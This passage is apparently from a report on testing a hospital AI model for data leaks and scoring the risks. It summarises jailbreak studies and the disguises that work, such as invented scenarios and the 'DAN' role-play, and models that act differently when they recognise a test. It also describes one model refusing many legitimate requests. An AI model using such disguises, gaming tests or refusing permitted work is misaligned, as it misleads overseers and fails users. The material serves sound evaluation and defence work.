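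The published "wrong" category combines leaks with mistaken refusals, so Grok-2's 18.3 per cent is not its leak rate, although the paper's discussion treats it as one. The test is also harsher than a system that checks access before retrieval, because it gives the model the forbidden record every time. Fazlija and colleagues reply that a single document often mixes facts a user may see with facts they may not, so filtering whole documents hides too much or too little. That is a fair reason to test the model as a second line of defence.

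Those scores are out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. A follow-up, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), tested newer small models on a newly generated company. GPT-5 nano was correct 74.7 per cent of the time overall, but only 1.9 per cent when users lied. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,897 correct answers from the earlier study. Its overall score rose from 55.3 to 77.0 per cent, and its score on unauthorised requests rose from 14.5 to 56.7 per cent. However, it became slightly worse at answering supervisors, and its score on a general reasoning test fell by 9.3 percentage points.

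The follow-up also provides a way to allow for lucky guesses. If a secret has *G* possible values and an attacker names the right one with probability *P*, the attacker's advantage is

(*P* − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*G*)

With four possible diagnoses, a porter who is right 40 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2. But some of that advantage may not come from the assistant. Fazlija and colleagues point out that job titles can predict salaries, and no protective measure can prevent that inference. A porter who knows that ward 6 treats cancer can likewise guess a diagnosis without the assistant. The testers should therefore also measure how often people guess correctly without it and compare the two results.

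*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on current models. It tested 11 model configurations as office agents that had to look up the relevant rules and records themselves. Each of the 100 tasks had two cases, nearly always with an identical request. The company's records showed that the user was entitled to what they wanted in the first case but not in the second. To pass, an agent had to do the work in the first case and avoid reading or doing anything forbidden in the second. Software scored the results from logs and the final state of the system, without using a model as judge.

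| Model | Pairs passed (95% interval) | Unauthorised cases where the only violation was reading protected data | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% (51.0–68.7) | 5.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% (50.0–68.3) | 34.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% (19.3–35.6) | 34.0% | 59.0% |

The top two are statistically tied but fail in opposite ways. Astra explicitly refused or deferred 31.8 per cent of legitimate requests. Neon never carried out a forbidden action such as a payment or disclosure, but it often opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. In the hospital, an assistant that read the neighbour's notes before refusing the porter would look safe to anyone who saw only its answer, even though the notes had entered the prompt and possibly the vendor's logs.

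In a separate set of tasks, Zhao and Lin improved four models' results by giving them a short checklist of conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held. On the 12 tasks with protected records, success rose from between 31 and 86 per cent to 100 per cent for the three models in the table, and to at least 97 per cent for the fourth. The models could apply the rules but often did not look for them first without the checklist. Twelve tasks are too few to conclude that a checklist would help as much elsewhere.

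These percentages describe particular sets of tasks and can't serve as general leak rates. The researchers chose some of the 100 tasks, and replaced five, after seeing how models performed. On the separate set, which they fixed in advance, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.3 per cent of pairs without the checklist, compared with 27.3 per cent on the 100 tasks. The later agents also had a much harder job, so the gap between Grok-2's 80.5 per cent in 2025 and Astra's 59.8 per cent doesn't mean that models have become worse.

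### How often models give forbidden answers

Many published tests measure how often a model answers requests that its developer wants it to refuse. The results may be useful to a hospital choosing a model, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model leaks data, since it can give dangerous advice without revealing anybody's data.

Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) compared five models in *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*. They collected attack prompts from public forums, code repositories and research papers, produced variations, and tried 2,000 prompts on each model between July and November 2025, which gives the often-quoted total of 10,000. Attacks succeeded 11.9 per cent of the time against Llama 2 70B, 21.5 per cent against Claude 3 Haiku, 23.4 per cent against GPT-4, 24.8 per cent against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29.8 per cent against Gemini 2.5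 Pro.

With 2,000 independent prompts, sampling error would be about two percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish Llama 2 from Gemini but not Claude from GPT-4. The true uncertainty is larger because many prompts were variations on the same attack. The results for particular kinds of attack are much less reliable. For prompts meant to override or expose the model's instructions, the success rates were 0, 25, 25, 75 and 100 per cent. All are multiples of 25, as they would be if the category contained only four prompts. If it did, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100 per cent would be compatible with a true rate below 50 per cent, yet the paper cites this result as its reason for advising against using that model where privileges matter.

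The ranking is also out of date. Four of the five models came out in 2024 or earlier, and the recommendation to use Llama 2 for "maximum security" would be poor advice for a hospital in late 2026. A model that resists public attack prompts can still be too weak to answer questions about drugs reliably.

The S&S Benchmark is much larger, with 44,872 questions on 76 kinds of risk, from harmful content to privacy leaks and weaknesses in the supply chain. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Safety and Security-Centered Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*. They drew the questions from real cases, laws and standards, and synthetic attacks, and put each one to each of eight models three times. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 14.8 per cent of the time in a conventional test and 27.6 per cent in theirs. The corresponding rates were 15.6 and 27.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and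 18.2 and 30.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

These scores are also out of date, but the increase shows a problem that remains. The same model looked almost twice as vulnerable when the researchers wrote harder attacks, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacks used. A very large set of questions reduces sampling error but can still leave out the one scenario that matters to a hospital.

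A Chinese test published in July 2026 covered 38 models. Dongbi Data, a company that runs a database of scientific literature, and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics wrote 313 high-risk questions on science and technology. These covered fields such as biochemistry and cybersecurity, according to 新华网 (Xinhua), in *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026). 沈春蕾 (2026), in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, gives the main results:

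| How the testers made the request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Directly | 7.6% |
| With an emotional appeal and examples | 26.5% |
| With an emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| With a dictated opening | 43.4% |
| Inside an invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Inside an invented scenario, with examples | 53.8% |

Disguising the request made it up to seven times as likely to succeed, and 21 of the models refused fewer than half of the requests that used the most effective disguise. Adding examples made invented scenarios slightly more effective but didn't help emotional appeals, so combining tricks doesn't always strengthen an attack.

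The testers also compared the answers with scientific literature. Of the answers that models gave, 55.1 per cent were both fairly reliable and highly open to misuse. A false recipe for something dangerous may do little harm, so a more knowledgeable model can be riskier even if attacks on it succeed no more often. These tests concern dangerous knowledge, so the hospital would be wrong to enter 53.8 per cent as the likelihood that its assistant will leak a diagnosis. The Chinese rules that set pass marks for such services are a separate matter.

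### Errors by automatic judges

People can't read tens of thousands of answers quickly, so many researchers use a language model to judge them. The model's error rate can be higher than the attack success or leak rate it is supposed to measure.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce mistakes in judging attacks by using five models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each decides whether an attack succeeded and rates its confidence. Judges that agreed better with human experts in earlier trials get slightly more weight. The attack counts as a success if judges with at least 70 per cent of the total weight vote yes, and as a failure if that share is below 50 per cent. In between, the judges' confidence decides the result, so two high-confidence votes against can outweigh three low-confidence votes in favour.

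The panel was right on 98.4 per cent of 2,000 expert-labelled answers according to one table, and 98.6 per cent according to the abstract. GPT-4o alone was right on 97.3 per cent. The panel's independence is doubtful because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are also among the models under test, and the judges might share blind spots with the models whose answers they judge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its own panel of three judges, which rated how sensitive 864 questions were. Agreement between those judges was only moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

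Even 98.4 per cent accuracy is too low to measure rare leaks reliably. The published figures imply that the panel marked about 2 per cent of harmless answers as successful attacks. Suppose a judge with that error rate examined 10,000 of the hospital assistant's answers, of which ten contained real leaks. It would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 200 harmless answers. The hospital would then report a leak rate of about 2.1 per cent when the true rate was 0.1 per cent.

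In principle, the hospital can correct for this. If the judge finds a share *s* of real leaks and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and the reported rate is *r*, the true rate is

(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

But when leaks are rare, *r* and *f* are almost equal. When *r* is 2.1 per cent, raising *f* from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent lowers the estimate from 0.1 per cent to zero, and nobody knows *f* that precisely.

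It is better for people to read all 210 or so flagged answers, which might take a day, and to check a random sample of the rest for leaks the judge missed. The hospital can also avoid using a model as the judge where a fixed check is enough, such as searching the answers for made-up words from the invented records or searching the access log for forbidden entries.

Fixed checks make errors too. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a scenario in which a filter meant to ignore refusals could also hide a leak of an employee's email address. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judge counted 19.6 per cent of prompt injection attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4 per cent. People would have to read the cases where the two disagree to tell which is more accurate.

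How doubtful answers are counted can also change a rate. *M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese test by 杨, 程 and colleagues with more than 170,000 items, uses a judge that can label an answer safe, unsafe or disputed, and counts disputed answers as safe. A hospital would probably want to count a possible leak as a leak until someone has checked it.

### Test questions that leak into training

Once researchers publish a test, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. A model may then do well on the test because it has seen the questions, and still fail on new ones.

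The fine-tuning experiment by Fazlija and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers to one version of their test and evaluated it on another that had new employees but the same rules and format. Its score rose by almost 22 percentage points. They did this openly to improve the model, which may well have learned something useful about access rights. But a developer whose training data happened to include similar material could get part of the same increase, and a buyer would see only the better score.

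The usual remedy is to replace the questions. *ACCESS DENIED INC* can generate a new company whenever researchers need one. 杨 and colleagues built their multiple-choice questions by having a model extract facts from reliable documents, so they can add a batch from new documents and delete it once it is outdated. Replacing questions works against memorised answers, but it is less effective if the new questions follow the same pattern as the old ones, because a model can learn the pattern.

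The hospital has an advantage because its test is unpublished, but it can easily lose that advantage, since the vendor hosts the model and may log every test prompt. The contract clause that prevents the vendor from training on patients' data should therefore cover the tests too. The hospital could also hold back some scenarios and use them only once, just before deciding whether to approve the assistant.

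### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt suggests a test. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models have become more likely to distinguish between tests and real use, so testers could miss dangerous behaviour before release.

If a model's training rewarded caution in conversations that looked like safety tests, the model may be more cautious in similar ones, without planning to deceive anyone. The measured leak rate would then be too low. It could also be too high, if the model treated an obviously invented patient as fiction and discussed her freely.

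Many tests are easy to recognise. The prompts in *ACCESS DENIED INC* list employees with randomly combined names, such as "War Patre", and require answers inside double curly brackets. The hospital's made-up words could also make a test recognisable, as could 300 questions about diagnoses from a porter's account in one afternoon.

The remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary work. The hospital can give its invented patients believable names and histories, use a plausible reference number as the marker instead of a strange word, and spread the attempts over several weeks and accounts, mixed with routine questions. It can also check whether recognising a test changes the assistant's behaviour by running the same attempts twice, once unchanged and once with a line saying that this is a security test. If the assistant leaks much less with the extra line, its behaviour depends on whether it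 recognises a test, and the lower figure is not very reliable. If the two rates are the same, the assistant may still have recognised both versions as tests.

Whether the model recognises a test matters less for the parts of the system that are ordinary software. A program that checks the porter's permissions before retrieval will block the neighbour's record either way. The hospital should test that program separately and rely on the model's judgement as little as possible.

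Once the assistant is in use, auditors can compare a sample of real conversations with the test results. Real attacks will be rare in the sample, so it gives a poor estimate of how often they succeed. But it can reveal ordinary leaks that the tests missed, such as an answer that tells a nurse about the wrong patient.

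## Turning findings into a risk score

To compare the risk from the porter's attack with the risk from an altered leaflet, assessors have to combine each measured success rate with estimates of how often people will try the attack and how much harm a success would do. NIST similarly separates the likelihood that somebody starts an attack from the likelihood that the attack causes harm. Natanzi and Tang name five things to rate: exposure (how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system), the feasibility of the attack, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and observability. They write the score as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), without specifying how to combine the ratings. Four common ways of combining them can rank the same scenarios differently.

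### The likelihood-severity matrix

Assessors assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, then read the risk level from a grid. The hospital might use this grid, though all the figures in it are invented.

| | Under $10,000 per event | $10,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Medium | High | High |
| 0.1 to 1 times a year | Low | Medium | High |
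| Less than 0.1 times a year | Low | Low | Medium |

The grid is easy to read, but each cell covers very different risks. The middle cell, for example, includes both an event that costs $10,000 and happens once every ten years on average, which works out to $1,000 a year, and one that costs $1 million and happens once a year. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) also found that risks with the same score could differ by a factor of almost a thousand, using numbers typical of published standards.

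The grid can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose staff use the assistant to pry into colleagues' sick leave 1.2 times a year, at a cost of $15,000 each time. The grid rates this risk high, though it averages $18,000 a year. A wrong answer about a dose might injure a patient 0.09 times a year, or about once in 11 years, at a cost of $900,000. That averages $81,000 a year, but the grid rates it low.

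*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example based on a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as frequent. The small spills have negligible severity, so their risk is medium, while the large spill has marginal or critical severity, so its risk is high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

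The example comes from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He argued that if frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless" because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. Let likelihood *p* and severity *s* each run from 0 to 1. A scenario is rated low if both are below 0.5, medium if one is above 0.5, and high if both are. Suppose every scenario satisfies *p* = 0.75 − *s*, so that more severe events are always rarer. A scenario with *s* = 0.4 has *p* = 0.35, so it is rated low, and its risk, *p* × *s*, is 0.14. A scenario with *s* = 0.6 has *p* = 0.15, so it is rated medium, although its risk is only 0.09. Every low-rated scenario here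 is riskier than every medium-rated one. A hospital's risks may follow a similar pattern, since minor snooping is common and mass theft of records is rare.

Some organisations replace the words with numbers and multiply them, so that a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 give a score of 6. Krisper objects that these numbers only show order, so multiplying them means no more than multiplying "high" by "moderate". In the hospital's grid, moving up one band can mean a tenfold increase in likelihood or a hundredfold increase in severity, yet either move would add one to a rank.

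Supporters of qualitative ranking argue that it is simpler and more transparent and needs less data, so officials are more likely to use it in a crisis. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports this argument but rejects it as a reason to rely mainly on such rankings. Talbot, a risk consultant, largely accepts Cox's findings but replies that the critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use in practice. Better definitions prevent some disagreements between assessors, but they can't solve the problem alone. The hospital's bands have exact boundaries, and the grid still ranks two risks in the wrong order.

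A matrix can be designed so that it never puts a larger risk in the lowest class and a smaller one in the highest. According to Krisper, Cox showed that a three-by-three matrix with equal bands can meet his consistency conditions in only one way, with five low cells, three medium and one high. That leaves little room to distinguish between risks. The hospital can reasonably use a matrix to display its results if it also keeps the estimates behind each rating and uses them to decide what to fix first.

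### DREAD

Microsoft developed DREAD to rank security threats. Assessors give each threat five ratings, usually from 0 to 10:

- Damage: how much harm a successful attack would do.
- Reproducibility: how easily the attack can be repeated.
- Exploitability: how little effort or skill it takes.
- Affected users: how many people it would harm.
- Discoverability: how easily somebody could find the weakness.

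The score is the average of the five, (Da + R + E + A + Di)/5. The ratings below are invented.

| Scenario | Da | R | E | A | Di | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A porter learns a neighbour's diagnosis | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 7.2 |
| An altered leaflet gives a fatal dose | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |

The porter's attack ranks first mainly because it is easy. Reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability make up three-fifths of the score, but all three describe how easy an attack is and often rise and fall together. An average can also give an impossible attack a high score. If exploitability is 0 and the other four ratings are 10, the score is still 8.

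The ratings depend heavily on who gives them. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), which applies DREAD to models used in education, warns that other experts would probably choose different values. Written scales help only if they suit the organisation. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) covers a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its damage scale gives 5 for information disclosure, 8 for compromising individuals' non-sensitive data, and 10 for destroying the system or its data, or for a loss of availability. The scale has no separate score for sensitive personal data, so an assessor could give a leaked HIV diagnosis a 5 and a brief outage a 10.

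Tete used only part of the method for his doctor's assistant. He rated damage, reproducibility and exploitability as high, medium or low, and did not combine the ratings. He rated denial of service high on all three, and information disclosure high for damage but medium for reproducibility and exploitability. He did not estimate how many patients either threat would affect, so these ratings may not mean that outages matter more than leaks.

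### Jia and colleagues' version of DREAD

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine DREAD with a matrix in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*. They first describe each real case on a "risk label card", which records what happened, what triggered it, how far it spread, and how hard it is to detect and control. The card also covers technical features, such as training and safety mechanisms, and social ones, such as how people use the system and who is responsible for it. One card describes users who got around ChatGPT's restrictions by telling it to play an unrestricted character called "DAN".

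Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, help fill in the cards. Software measures how similar their answers are and picks the answer that agrees best with the rest. If agreement is too low, three human experts review the card independently, and two more settle remaining disputes. In a trial on 100 cases, agreement was 0.89 with this procedure, compared with 0.74 for purely human labelling, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

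Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The six models could all make the same mistake, and no expert would review the card because the models agreed. The hospital could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the cards on which the models agree.

The final collection has 523 cards, covering January 2021 to December 2024. Jia and colleagues attribute 255 cases to faults that arose inside the model without an attacker, such as false statements, and 268 to deliberate attack or misuse. They divide these into nine categories and 28 types.

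To score a risk, assessors give each of the five DREAD factors a value from 1 to 9 and calculate

severity = 0.6 × Da + 0.4 × A

likelihood = 0.4 × R + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × Di

The weights come from experts who compared the factors in pairs. For example, they judged damage to be 1.5 times as important as the number of affected users, which gives the 0.6 and 0.4. The two results then go into Jia and colleagues' matrix:

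| | Occasional (1 to 3) | Probable (over 3, up to 7) | Frequent (over 7, up to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (over 7, up to 9) | Medium | High | High |
| Medium (over 3, up to 7) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Slight (1 to 3) | Low | Low | Low |

Jia and colleagues tried the method on a study of a search engine's chatbot, which answered 500 questions about 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54 per cent of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 per cent could lead to serious injury or death. The team gave damage a 9, reproducibility 7, exploitability 8, affected users 9 and discoverability 6. Severity is therefore 9 and likelihood 7.2, so the risk is high. The result is sensible, but one obvious case is a weak test of a method meant mainly to separate less obvious cases.

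This method reverses the order of the hospital's two scenarios. The porter's attack has a severity of 5.0 and a likelihood of 9.0, so its risk is medium. The altered leaflet has a severity of 7.4 and a likelihood of 3.4, so its risk is high. Separating severity from likelihood prevents an easy attack from outranking a deadly one just because it is easy.

But the matrix gives identical results for "probable" and "frequent". Protective measures could therefore reduce the likelihood of the porter's attack from 9.0 to 3.1 without changing its risk level, while lowering the leaflet's exploitability by one point would reduce its likelihood to 3.0 and its risk to medium.

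The severity formula also undervalues grave harm to one person. Suppose the assistant reveals the address of a patient who is hiding from a violent former partner. If damage is rated 9, the maximum, and affected users are rated 1, severity is 5.8, so the risk cannot be higher than medium. Even with maximum damage, severity exceeds 7 only if the rating for affected users is above 4. Under FIPS 199, a threat to one person's life is enough for a high rating, and a hospital should keep that rule.

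Jia and colleagues consider hidden faults especially worrying because users can't recognise them, but their formula gives these faults a low discoverability rating, which reduces the risk score. The rating combines how easily attackers can find a weakness, which increases the danger, with how easily users such as nurses can notice an error, which reduces it. Assessors should rate these separately.

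*MCPThreatHive* (2026) does the opposite in its adaptation of DREAD, multiplying the score by 1.10 when defenders would find an attack hard to observe. It also multiplies the score by 1.20 for attacks on the model's interpretation of text and by 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools together. If all three multipliers apply, a medium score of 6.0 becomes 9.1, which is critical, and any starting score above about 6.6 reaches the maximum of 10. The most serious threats then can't be ranked against each other.

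In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a study of a healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) choose the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) over DREAD because CVSS ratings are standardised and linked to known software weaknesses. CVSS rates exploitability on factors such as how complex an attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. The hospital should still check the assumptions behind a published CVSS score before using it. In *LLM in the Middle*, for example, the score for wasting a model's tokens is higher when the attacker needs no privileges than when the attacker needs high ones.

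### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm over a year, usually in money:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital expects 50 attempts a year to obtain a patient's diagnosis through the assistant, 3 per cent of them succeed, and each disclosure costs $200,000. The expected loss is 50 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $300,000 a year. If checking permissions before retrieval cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $50,000 a year. The hospital could then compare the average saving of $250,000 a year with the price of the check, which it couldn't do using a matrix.

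The average doesn't describe a typical year, because the hospital can't have one and a half disclosures. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chances are as follows.

| Loss in one year | At a 3% success rate | At a 0.5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least $200,000 | 78% | 22% |
| At least $400,000 | 44% | 2.6% |
| At least $600,000 | 19% | 0.2% |
| At least $1 million | 1.7% | Under 0.01% |

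A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Krisper recommends comparing this curve with the losses the organisation is willing to risk, because two risks with the same average can be very different. A loss of $100,000 every year and a loss of $10 million once a century both average $100,000 a year, but only the second might close a hospital.

The table still treats the three inputs as known. In practice, the hospital might be 90 per cent confident that there will be between 25 and 100 attempts a year, that between 1 and 9 per cent will succeed, and that a disclosure will cost between $50,000 and $800,000. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $12,500, and multiplying the three highest gives $7.2 million. But all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

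A Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. Software draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values together and repeats the process thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the middle result is still $300,000, but 90 per cent of results are between about $45,000 and $2 million. A hospital that reported only $300,000 would leave out this uncertainty. The average of all the results is about $580,000, almost twice the single-value estimate, because the highest results are much further from the middle than the lowest.

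Even if all 300 attempts in a test fail, the result should be reported as a range, because the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

The number of attempts is often the hardest input to estimate, because logs may not include unnoticed attacks. The number can also depend on the success rate. If a porter finds an easy way to read records, he may tell his colleagues, and attempts will increase. A simulation that draws the two numbers independently would then underestimate how often very large losses occur.

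The loss per disclosure depends on whose losses are counted. A hospital might pay a small fine for revealing a diagnosis that leads to a patient losing his job. If the hospital counts only its own losses, it will spend too little on protecting him. It can include an estimate of patients' losses, but some harms, such as deaths, are better reported separately as well, because readers can't see them in a dollar total.

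Krisper argues that organisations should always prefer quantitative methods. His research group was developing one at the time, so he isn't neutral, but his arithmetic supports the criticism of matrices. He also accepts that assessors who use numbers can still overlook an important factor, and that it may take years to find out whether an estimate was good. Expected loss with ranges is the best of the four methods for helping the hospital choose between protective measures, as long as the hospital treats the result as an estimate and shows which inputs are guesses.

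### Entropy weighting

An organisation that tracks several risk indicators has to decide how much weight to give each one. Entropy weighting calculates the weights from the data rather than from expert judgement, and gives more weight to indicators that vary more between cases.

Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the value of indicator *j* in case *i*, with *n* cases in all and higher values meaning more risk. When the indicators already share a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation has three steps. First, divide each value by the indicator's total, so that the shares add up to 1:

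*p*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

Then calculate the indicator's entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the cases:

*E*ⱼ = −(1 / ln *n*) × Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ

If all the cases are equal, *E*ⱼ is 1. If one case has the whole total, *E*ⱼ is 0. Finally, turn the differences from 1 into weights:

*W*ⱼ = (1 − *E*ⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − *E*ₖ)

In an invented example, a hospital compares four wards on three indicators, including the share of patient records that its AI assistant will open without checking permissions.

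| | Records without a permission check | Unusual queries | Sensitive words in answers | Entropy-weighted score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Ward B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Ward C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Ward D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.985 | | |
| **Weight** | **0** | **0.89** | **0.11** | | |

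The permission indicator has the same very poor value on all four wards, so each ward accounts for a quarter of the indicator's total. The entropy is −(1 / ln 4) × 4 × (¼ × ln ¼) = 1, so the indicator's weight is zero. Ward A therefore scores only 0.11, although 90 per cent of its records have no permission check. If the hospital fixed the problem equally on every ward, no score would change.

This is harmless if the hospital only wants to know which ward to visit first, because an indicator with the same value everywhere can't affect the order. But it matters a lot if the hospital compares the score with a fixed limit, because the weights reflect differences between cases rather than how dangerous something is.

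### Zhang, Lyu and Li's framework

*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and Li, 2025) uses entropy weighting in a system that monitors a model while people use it. The paper proposes three static indicators: the frequency of sensitive words, the distribution of biased words, and the share of abusive requests. The two dynamic indicators are a real-time risk level and the rate of abnormal calls to the model by other software, such as unusually frequent requests for medical records.

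The system sorts the results into four levels, each with its own response.

| Level | Score | Abnormal calls | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 0.35 | Under 10% | Regular monitoring |
| Medium | 0.35 to under 0.60 | 10% to under 15% | Masking of data |
| High | 0.60 to under 0.75 | 15% to under 20% | Return to an earlier version of the model |
| Critical | 0.75 or more | 20% or more | Immediate blocking |

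These rules don't cover a case where the score is low but a quarter of the calls are abnormal. A cautious operator would act on whichever of the two indicates the higher risk.

Zhang, Lyu and Li add a step before the entropy calculation. They rescale each indicator so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − min *x*ⱼ) / (max *x*ⱼ − min *x*ⱼ)

They call this interquartile standardisation, but the formula uses the minimum and maximum, not the quartiles. It puts indicators with different units on one scale but makes the weights unstable. If an indicator is equal everywhere, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a special rule to give that indicator no weight. If only one value differs, even slightly, the formula stretches the difference across the whole scale. In the hospital's example, changing ward D's permission figure from 0.90 to 0.91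 would turn the four values into 0, 0, 0 and 1. The indicator's weight would jump to 53 per cent because of a difference that might be a rounding error.

The score they tested uses only two of the five indicators:

R = 0.409 × frequency of sensitive words + 0.591 × rate of abnormal calls

Zhang, Lyu and Li don't show the data behind the two weights, so nobody can check them. They also define R as √(T² + I²), where T is the threat level and I is the scope of the impact. If T and I each run from 0 to 1, this R can reach 1.41, but the table of levels stops at 1.

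According to the paper, the response time for attacks in which users make the model play a role to escape its rules fell from 210 to 50 milliseconds, compared with a static assessment. False alarms fell from 8.7 to 4.5 per cent. The paper also claims that, with additional defences around the model, the system intercepted 89 per cent of attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, up from 37 per cent.

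Zhang, Lyu and Li describe their experiments too thinly to support these claims. They don't name the model they tested or say how many attacks and harmless requests they used. A fall in false alarms from 8.7 to 4.5 per cent could be convincing with 10,000 requests but would mean little with 100. Some of the figures also conflict. The detection delay is 50 milliseconds in one place and up to 15 seconds in another. They attribute the 8.7 per cent first to a static method and later to a rival system called GUARDIAN, for which another passage gives 8.2 per cent. The table reports a fall in "data leakage" from 28 to 3.8 per cent, while the text uses the same figures for an attack that only tries to find out whether a record was in the training data.

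The choice of indicators is a problem for a hospital even if the results are correct. A summary of an HIV patient's record is full of sensitive words, so legitimate work could raise the score, while a porter who asked one question about his neighbour might barely affect it. The hospital could use such a system to notice unusual activity, but not to decide how dangerous the assistant is.

Li, Qi and Fang, in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, apply a broader framework to AI in clinical care but give only qualitative judgements. They acknowledge that measuring the factors and setting their weights are still unsolved. Whichever method it uses, the hospital can check whether the order of its risks depends more on the weights than on the evidence by trying several reasonable sets of weights and seeing if the order changes.

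### Averages, worst scores and totals

Assessors may also want one figure for the whole assistant. If nine scenarios score 2 out of 10 and one scores 9, the average is 2.7, which looks reassuring. Adding ten trivial scenarios that score 1 would lower the average to 1.85 without making anybody safer, so an organisation could improve its result by padding its list.

If a system's overall score is its worst scenario score, the organisation can't dilute a 9 with lower scores. This is equivalent to the highest-level rule for data and has similar drawbacks. A system with one scenario at 9 gets the same overall score as a system with ten, so fixing nine of the ten makes no difference. As with labels, a single mistaken rating can also determine the result.

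The hospital can add up the expected losses as long as the scenarios don't count the same event twice. It can use the total to set a budget and the worst scenario to see what could prevent approval. It should report both, along with the number of scenarios at each level, and decide separately how much risk to accept.

When every step in a scenario must succeed, the steps' chances should be multiplied, rather than averaged or replaced by the worst score. The referral-letter attack has four such steps, from filing the letter to loading the image. Suppose their chances are 50, 40, 10 and 5 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole attack works is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, whereas the average is about 26 per cent. If the hospital stops browsers from loading outside images, the chance that this route works falls to zero, but the average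 falls only to 25 per cent.

### Counting sensitivity once

NIST bases its sensitivity levels on harm, so a level already measures severity, and assessors shouldn't add it to the score as another factor.

Suppose assessors rate severity, sensitivity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiply the ratings. Leaking a patient record scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and leaking a staff rota scores 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The patient record leak scores nine times as high, although its severity rating is only three times as high and its likelihood is the same. The extra factor of three comes from counting the same harm twice, once under severity and again under sensitivity.

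Assessors should use the sensitivity level as a starting point for severity and then adjust it for the scenario. They should take the level of the data that the scenario exposes, not the level of the whole assistant. Otherwise, every leaked rota would look as serious as a leaked diagnosis. They should also use the rating for the security aim at risk. If someone alters a leaflet, for example, the integrity rating applies, even though anyone may read the leaflet.

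The adjustment should reflect facts that the label leaves out, such as whether the attacker can identify the patient. The label may already reflect the number of people affected, because the Chinese national standard allows a large volume of personal data to justify a higher grade. If it does, a separate increase for "affected users" counts the volume twice. Jia and colleagues account for sensitivity when they assess damage, rating leaked medical records as high risk, leaked incomes as medium and leaked hobbies as low.

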